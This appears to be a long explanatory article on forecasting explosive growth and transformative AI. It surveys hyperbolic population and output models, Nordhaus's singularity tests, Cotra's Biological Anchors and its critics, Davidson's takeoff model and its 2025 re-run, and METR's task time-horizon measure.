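| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion | 23 percent |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 270 percent |

The real population was above the curve in 1974 and 1987. It fell below only around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The growth rate had stopped rising decades earlier. It peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, when the equation required only 1.6 percent, and then declined. From 1984 on, the equation required more than 2.3 percent. The lead built up in the 1960s and 1970s kept the population above the curve for roughly another decade, so comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure well before comparing totals.

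Demographers objected from the start that the prediction was absurd. One of their arguments, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. That is true, and it means that population must depart from the curve before the curve reaches infinity, but it doesn't show when. It would have been of little help in 1960, because the equation's doubling time drops below nine months only in the spring of 2025, when the predicted population is already about 120 billion.

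The better objection was that the equation combines births and deaths into one growth rate. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boom came from better survival, thanks to sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease, and that people were not having many more children. Better survival can speed up growth only until few people die young, and parents who expect their children to live usually have smaller families. City life, education and contraception also reduced family size. People had fewer children as they became richer, whereas the equation assumed that gains in a society's capabilities would always speed up population growth.

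Income only partly explains why fertility falls. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They think none of the usual explanations accounts for it. The cause hardly matters for the 1960 forecast, because its equation had no term that would let fertility fall.

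Von Foerster and colleagues hoped people would intervene. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and Spears thinks it would probably have fallen even without coercive policies such as China's. The population still grows by about 0.8 percent a year because death rates have fallen too. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent.

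### Roodman's model of world output

Output per person kept rising as population growth slowed, so world output stayed closer to its old path than population did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the 1960 idea to *gross world product* (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its main series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. A hyperbolic curve fits it well and reaches infinity in 2047.

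A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman also built a *stochastic* model, which includes chance, using mathematics developed for pricing financial options. In the model, average growth can rise more than proportionally with GWP, while random shocks push GWP up or down. The shocks have lasting effects because a setback leaves a smaller economy from which to grow. Roodman estimated the model's parameters from the historical series, then ran it 10,000 times from the start of the series and 10,000 times from the end, varying the parameters slightly each time.

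When Roodman's model starts from 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. When it starts from the actual level of output in 2019, the median is 2047, and the 95 percent confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinity merely possible. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations give about 3 percent or less.

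Roodman's simulations, like those of World3, leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, as he acknowledges. The 5.5-year margin given in 1960 also leaves it out.

He tested the model's structure by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range, with no pattern over time. But GWP was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

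The recent shortfall resembles the one in the population data. Roodman's smooth curve passes through $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies that

GWP ≈ $30.7 quadrillion / (years left)^1.79

The curve gives about $79 trillion for 2019, only 7 percent above the real figure. But it also implies that the economy was growing by 6.4 percent a year, when it had grown by only about 3.7 percent a year since 2000, enough to double. Similarly, in the 1980s the world population total still fitted its curve, but the growth rate no longer did. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

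### One curve or several phases

The oldest figures are partly guesswork. In the accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman admits that speaking of GWP as "observed" over millennia stretches the truth. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of earlier output are largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant living standard. The good fit to ancient GWP is therefore not independent support for the 1960 curve, because it largely reuses the population evidence.

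Even large errors in the early data would not remove the acceleration. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, GWP rose from $1.6 billion to $741 billion, doubling nearly nine times, or about once every 1,300 years. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time is still between 1,200 and 1,500 years. From 1820 to 2019 it was 30 years. But the data are too poor to show whether growth sped up continuously or in jumps, because there are only a handful of uncertain points, and the first two are 5,000 years apart.

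The economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 became the first to study output over such a span, reads the record as a series of growth phases: foraging, farming and industry. Output grows exponentially within each phase, and the growth rate rises sharply between phases. Roodman's own test gives this reading some support. A jump to faster but steady growth would make output higher than his model predicts during the jump and lower afterwards, once the model predicts further acceleration.

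If Hanson is right, there is no date at which the curve reaches infinity. Growth stays steady until something starts another phase, so several decades of steady growth are no sign that acceleration has ended. The few past transitions give almost no indication of when the next would come, but they suggest that it could be large. If the average doubling time shrank again by the same factor as it did around 1820, it would fall from 30 years to about eight months. Neither of the two readings implies that growth of 3 percent a year is permanent. They disagree mainly about whether a forecaster can predict a date from the historical curve.

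### Could AI restore the feedback?

The argument that AI could bring back accelerating growth starts from the loop that drove the population curve. In its simplest form, technology (A) improves at a rate proportional to the number of people (L) who might have ideas, and the population is whatever technology can feed:

A′/A = cL and L = A, so L′ = cL²

This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1, almost exactly the 1960 equation. If people stop turning extra output into extra children and L stays constant, technology improves at the constant rate cL and growth is only exponential. That change would explain both why population stopped following its curve and why output growth has recently been steadier than Roodman's model implies.

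In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restore the link by converting money into researchers. A richer society doesn't have more children, but it can buy more computers. If these can do research, L again grows with output and the equation again produces hyperbolic growth.

New ideas may also become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing the rate of improvement by A^θ accounts for this, where θ measures how quickly research gets harder. If the workforce grows with output, b becomes 1 − θ, so growth still accelerates as long as θ is below 1. If L is constant, growth slows over time for any θ above zero. The same research difficulty can therefore lead to accelerating or slowing growth, depending on whether the workforce responds to output.

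Roodman reaches a similar conclusion from a standard economic model. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output per year. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. If reinvestment over each generation increases every input by the economy's yearly output at the start of that generation, yearly output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. If technology stays fixed, it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Robert Solow's growth models, which economists have used since the 1950s, avoid the explosion because they assume that labour and technology grow at constant rates whatever the economy does. Roodman remarks that Solow in effect built the constant growth into his model.

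He does not expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread and a process that moves in finite steps produces very large numbers instead of infinite ones. When he added natural resources that production depletes, the simulated economy took off and then crashed, much as in World3. He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI.

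The argument depends on how completely machines can replace people. If AI does most research but still needs human experimenters, or if a growing economy still needs human workers in some essential job, the fixed supply of people can limit how fast research or the economy grows.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, whose small growth model removed the collapse from World3, centred *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; published in an economics journal in 2021) on this condition. He defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, labour is constant or grows slowly, while computers and software, or "information capital", rapidly become more productive. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers can replace labour with this capital. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers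 eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more of itself, and growth accelerates.

In one simulation Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held labour constant and let the productivity of capital rise by 10 percent a year. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on the chart. Wages also grew faster and faster, because total output rose much faster than labour's share of it fell.

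The growth rate in Nordhaus's model rises without limit, which he calls a singularity, but output is finite in every year because technology is exogenous. As Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the productivity of capital endogenous by letting it rise as the economy accumulates data. Growth is then hyperbolic, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

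Nordhaus derived six tests from his model and applied them to United States data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated the exercise, keeping three of the tests and adding other measures for a total of 12 indicators. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
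|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
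| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus found that the elasticity was close to 1 but could not tell from the data whether it was above or below 1. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. The sixth test addressed the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving other industries in ways the statistics overlooked, measured productivity in those industries should have surged, but it had not.

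For the two positive tests, he estimated how long the trends would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach its threshold. He called such projections primitive. They assume that the shares rise at a constant pace, although the hypothesis he was testing is that capital accumulates faster and faster. If the pace increases, the thresholds could be reached earlier than he projected in 2015.

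The Stanford lab's reason for dropping the fourth test also weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. If capital drives growth and becomes much more productive, the ratio of capital to output could fall as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus counted the lack of a rise in this ratio as evidence against a singularity.

Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Two of its 12 indicators show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both were rising before the current AI boom. The lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, so an old trend counts as evidence if it simply continues, and neither result means that the trend has accelerated. Growth in output, output per hour and overall productivity all remain near their usual levels.

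These neutral results count against the claim that an explosion had already begun by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about the next decade, because the lab chose measures that shift once AI has changed the economy and left out more speculative ones that might shift earlier.

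## Forecasts from computing power: Biological Anchors and its revisions

Forecasters who want earlier notice than the Stanford lab's economic indicators can give have to track something that changes sooner. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tracked the computation that developers use to train AI systems. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she forecast when a developer could afford to train a transformative model ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). She defined this as a single AI model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

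The median answer was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that most of the assumptions in the forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, had proved right but that its date was about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to its estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

### Six estimates of the computation required

In 2020, nobody knew how much computation training a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough, and looked for ways to estimate how much computation had gone into making one. A 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI sets out her six "anchors", measured in arithmetic operations. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

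| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-scale network learns from feedback that takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | The network has as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
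| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations at a rate of 10¹⁵ a second. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because a figure near 10²⁴ would have implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. The evolution anchor assumes 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with about the processing power of a nematode worm.

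For the three network anchors, Cotra used a formula that amounts to

training computation = F × H × D

F is the computation the network does while handling as much information as a person handles in one second. She set it at 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. D is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. She expected the network to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and her results imply roughly as many examples. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network improved it.

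A customer-service system might need a horizon of only seconds or minutes, because it is usually clear at once whether a reply makes sense. Abilities that evolution shaped over generations might need years. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations. Cotra thought the horizon could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

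She then gave the three network anchors a total weight of 65 percent, including 30 percent for the medium horizon. She gave genome and evolution 10 percent each and lifetime 5 percent, and reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. The middle of the resulting distribution is close to the medium-horizon network, roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3.

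### When a developer could pay for it

Such a training run becomes feasible as developers spend more, computation gets cheaper, and algorithms improve. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow rapidly until 2025 and then more slowly, doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

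At these rates, growth in spending multiplies effective compute by about 1.41 a year, and falling prices and better algorithms each multiply it by about 1.32. Together they multiply it by about 2.5 a year until one of the limits is reached.

Combining this growth with the anchors gave an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra thought these figures were too high for early dates, because the model left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI by then. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

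Holden Karnofsky, who used the report heavily in his own thinking about timelines, defended it while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he recommended using it to set limits on the date of transformative AI. This use makes sense because training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives by any route. An earlier arrival would not refute such a bound. But the bound depends on how fast effective compute grows, and the report's forecast of that growth has turned out to be wrong.

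### Davidson's model: automation in stages

In Bio Anchors, hardware and algorithms improve at a set pace however capable AI becomes, and AI has no effect until the transformative model exists. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required but made the pace of progress an outcome of the model. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including some in AI research.

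Davidson measured capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that automating them would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Davidson's takeoff runs from when AI could automate 20 percent of tasks to when it could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from about the point where Davidson's ends.

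The *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating the correlation between brain size and IQ suggested only two.

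Automation speeds up research in the model through the same arithmetic that raises economic output. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles even if AI only matches what people used to produce on its half. If AI produces vastly more than that, output rises further, until the human tasks become the bottleneck. When AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between

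1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

where the exponent 3 reflects Davidson's guess about substitutability. Automating 20 percent of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50 percent by 2 to 8, and automating 75 percent by 4 to 64.

When AI is applied to research, it helps to produce its successors, which creates a feedback loop. Davidson also assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, after which spending grows faster. Two things slow the loop: research gets harder as it advances, and AI can't substitute for laboratory equipment or for the computers that run experiments. How quickly research gets harder also determines whether the loop could keep accelerating without more hardware.

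He estimated the length of takeoff in steps. At about half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. Modeling investment more carefully, still with no help from AI, raised the estimate to about 12 years, and adding automation cut it to 5. A Monte Carlo simulation then gave a median of about 3 years. Its random draws tended to produce a narrower gap and allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in 10 percent of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10 percent.

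The loop also brings the timeline forward, as Davidson showed by running both models with the same requirement:

| Computation needed with 2020 algorithms | Bio Anchors: transformative AI | Davidson: AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

His milestone is the more demanding of the two, so the shift is larger than the table shows. He attributed about six years of the shift to help from earlier AI systems and two to faster growth in spending, with factors that slow progress partly offsetting these gains. If developers could make up for a smaller training run by running the finished system for longer on each task, the date would be about five years earlier still.

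That last feature explains why accounts of the model give two different dates. A single run at Davidson's best-guess settings, with the trade-off included, reaches full automation around 2040. The median of his 10,000 simulated runs, which draw the requirement from Cotra's whole distribution, is 2043, compared with 2053 in the version of Bio Anchors he used.

If the computation needed for full automation stays fixed, lowering the amount needed for AI to do a fifth of all tasks widens the gap between the two. A wider gap makes takeoff slower but, counterintuitively, brings full automation earlier, because AI that can do a fifth of tasks arrives sooner and has longer to help with research.

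Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements he knew of showed a doubling time of one to two years. He called this assumption conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

### The 2025 re-run

In February 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with figures that Epoch AI had since collected on actual growth. Alexander uses the comparison to explain where both forecasts went wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. Their largest error by far was in algorithms, which became 3 times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

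Growth of 3.6 times a year with algorithms at 1.3 implies that physical computation grew about 2.8 times a year in the forecasts. The real figure was about 3.6, which happens to match the forecast total. With these numbers it is possible to correct each error separately and see how long a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes to cross:

| Physical computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
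|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (forecast) | 1.3 times (forecast) | 3.6 times | 22 |
| 3.6 times (actual) | 1.3 times (forecast) | 4.6 times | 18 |
| 2.8 times (forecast) | 3.0 times (actual) | 8.3 times | 13 |
| 3.6 times (actual) | 3.0 times (actual) | 10.7 times | 12 |

The last column is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth. For 3.6 the logarithm is 0.556, and for 10.7 it is 1.03. Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years of error.

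Counting 22 years from 2020 gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's 2052. Most of the difference comes from the slowdown she expected after 2025. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year until then and 2.5 a year afterwards, it closes the gap around 2048, and the limits she placed on each trend delay it further. At the real growth rate, it would close the gap in late 2031 if that rate lasted.

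Crox's corrected model moved the date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures account for only about half of that shift, since on their own they moved the date to late 2034, although Alexander presents the 2030 date as the result of entering them. Crox also lowered the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more computation. Crox put the best systems of 2024 at around 10²⁷ effective operations, a little over five orders of magnitude short of full automation.

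With both changes, the central settings gave a date of late 2028. The 2030 figure averages that scenario with a faster one ending in 2026 and a slower one ending in 2035.

The evidence for the two changes differs greatly in quality. Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from records of real training runs. The 2.5 percent is Crox's judgement, informed by early tests of AI on research tasks, and he gave 1 to 10 percent as a reasonable range. He found that values within that range changed the result little, but that a value such as 0.25 or 15 percent would change it substantially.

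### Why the algorithm estimate was so low

Cotra wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", the part of the model on which she had spent the least time. She said in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the draft, that she had focused mostly on its high-level structure.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition systems. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement by a factor of 1.7 each year.

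Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could test their ideas directly on image recognition, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure how much computing power it took. Progress towards one would therefore have to come as a by-product of work on other problems. It might also require separate advances in several areas, such as language, vision and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

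The measured rate of 1.7 was too low, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further, to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the low measurement accounts for roughly 70 percent of the shortfall from 3.0, and the adjustment accounts for the rest. If Cotra had used the image-recognition figure unadjusted, crossing the gap would still have taken about 18 years.

Alexander attributes the low measurement to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements, while many were still available at the frontier. Cotra had expected progress to be slower on a broad and difficult goal than on a narrow benchmark, but it was faster.

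The replacement figure is also questionable, because progress in algorithms is harder to measure than progress in hardware, and some improvements work only at certain scales. Critics say Epoch AI's method does not distinguish between making existing models cheaper to run and making larger models better. Crox's slow scenario therefore assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

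### Which criticisms held up

Although it is too early to check the 2050 date, the projected growth rates can already be compared with actual data, and the comparison settles several of the arguments that critics made at the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why the amount of computation in a brain, let alone in evolution, should predict how much a very different machine would need. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the forecast date. In *Bio Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the debate, Alexander paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end, someone would still be publishing a biological estimate that 30 years remained.

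The last claim has held up poorly so far. Bio Anchors put the milestone 32 years away in 2020, Davidson's revision put it 20 years away in 2023, and Crox's put it about 5 years away in 2025. In early 2026, Alexander judged that the new paradigm hadn't appeared either. He considered the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by computing for longer, a significant change but too small to break the framework. Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up better. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster in the meantime, so the date would be earlier either way. Existing methods turned out to be faster than Cotra had assumed.

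His doubts about the anchors are harder to test. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out and leave an average near the most plausible value. That is true of the median, but the choice matters otherwise. In Davidson's comparison, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ operations delays the date under Bio Anchors by 19 years. The short-horizon and long-horizon networks are five orders of magnitude apart, which takes nine years to cover at growth of 3.6 times a year, an effect as large as the error from algorithms. If growth continues at 10.7 times a year, covering the same gap takes only about five years, so the choice of anchor matters less than it did in 2020.

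Alexander also rules out the shortest horizon, because AI systems had mastered tasks that take people seconds, and were completing some that take hours, without being transformative. This is some evidence against it, but Cotra's horizon is the time that feedback takes during training, and a system trained on short feedback may still learn to do long tasks.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that an apparently elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. In his view, the main one was the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, a developer can eventually afford to meet any computing requirement, however large. He was wrong about which input would matter, since Cotra's forecast of computing prices was roughly right. But he also mentioned that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper about image classifiers, and his general point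 about the model's dependence on so few inputs has held up better than any other criticism of the report.

The Direct Approach, a later model from Epoch AI, supports his argument. It estimates the computation transformative AI would require from the regular improvement in AI performance with scale, without using biological anchors. With growth rates extrapolated from history, it gives a median of 2036 and a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* replaces those rates with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The chance by 2050 then falls below 50 percent, mostly because the forecasters expected much slower algorithmic progress and spending growth.

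Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms as single fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. His adaptation of the model gave a median of 2036.

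He was right about the overconfidence, since Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates now near the middle of the debate. Distributions would have fixed this only if they had been wide enough. If Cotra had kept her growth in physical computation but let the doubling time for algorithms vary between one and three years, which covers most of the measurements then available, every run would have crossed the gap in 16 to 22 years. The actual doubling time of seven or eight months gives 13 years, which is outside that range. Davidson did run a Monte Carlo simulation, but it moved the date by which 10 percent of runs had reached the milestone only from 2031 to late 2029.

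A critique of Davidson's model on the Effective Altruism Forum concerns its structure. The critic noticed that if the hardest tasks become harder to automate, the model makes the easiest ones easier. The cause is a shortcut in the code. Davidson's users choose the requirement for full automation, R, and the gap, G, and the program derives every other threshold from those two numbers:

computation to automate 20 percent of tasks = R / G

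computation to automate 5 percent of tasks = R / G^1.36

At the best-guess settings, with R at 10³⁶ and G at 10⁴, automating 20 percent of tasks takes 10³² operations and automating 5 percent takes about 4 × 10³⁰. A user who decides that the last and hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation, but has not changed their view of the easier ones, would raise R to 10³⁹ and G to 10⁷. This leaves the 20 percent threshold unchanged but lowers the 5 percent threshold to about 3 × 10²⁹, a twelfth of its previous value. Investors in the model therefore wake up about two and a half years earlier, which the user did not intend.

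Davidson could reply that if the harder tasks vary widely in difficulty, the easier ones may too. That would justify some link between the two ends of the curve, but not necessarily this one. When the critic changed the code so that thresholds below 20 percent stayed fixed, takeoff in the example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic made a similar objection to the result that a slower takeoff makes full automation arrive earlier. That result follows when only the gap changes, but whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make AI less useful in research. With a wider gap, lower substitutability in research and no trade-off between training and thinking time, Davidson's model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation.

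The critique correctly describes the code, but we can't tell from the growth data whether the real curve has a different shape. The critique has little effect on Davidson's original median. It affects Crox's re-run more, because the re-run calculated the requirement for full automation from the bottom end of the curve, which the critic distrusted. Davidson thought the step from about 1 to 20 percent was probably at least as large as the step from 20 to 100 percent, but his code makes it about half as large. If both steps are four orders of magnitude, Crox's requirement could rise as much as a hundredfold. With growth of 10.7 times a year, that would delay full automation by up to two years.

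## Extending the trend in task length: the AI 2027 timelines model

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model both depend on an amount of computation that nobody can check in advance. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave forecasters a measure they could observe directly, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The following month the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The accompanying timelines model extended METR's trend until AI could outperform the best programmers at the leading AI company.

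### What a time horizon measures

METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of the task is the average (geometric mean) time that people took when they succeeded. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR then fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve amounts to

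chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

where L is the length of the task, and H and b are the numbers that best fit the agent's results. When L equals H the chance is one half, so H is the 50 percent *time horizon*. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, the 50 percent horizon was about an hour and the 80 percent horizon about 15 minutes. That corresponds to a b of 1, and it implies a 20 percent chance of success on a four-hour task.

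A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The horizon isn't a sharp boundary. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different AI systems on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks can't do this because AI soon gets nearly everything right and researchers have to start again with a harder test. METR combined three sets of tasks, the easiest of which take people 1 to 30 seconds. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

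In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time came out as follows:

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. In the other rows the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 percent lower than before, and GPT-5 scored 55 percent higher, which made the line between them steeper.

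The measure works only while there are tasks that the best AI fails. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon, as Understanding AI explains. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this result already made her January forecast of 24 hours by year-end look much too low, although she did not take the exact figure literally. The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling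 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may account for some of the recent speed-up. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, a doubling every 2.6 months. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the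 horizon doubled every 3.7 months. These rates are based on only three noisy measurements, and even the slower one is almost twice as fast as the trend since 2019.

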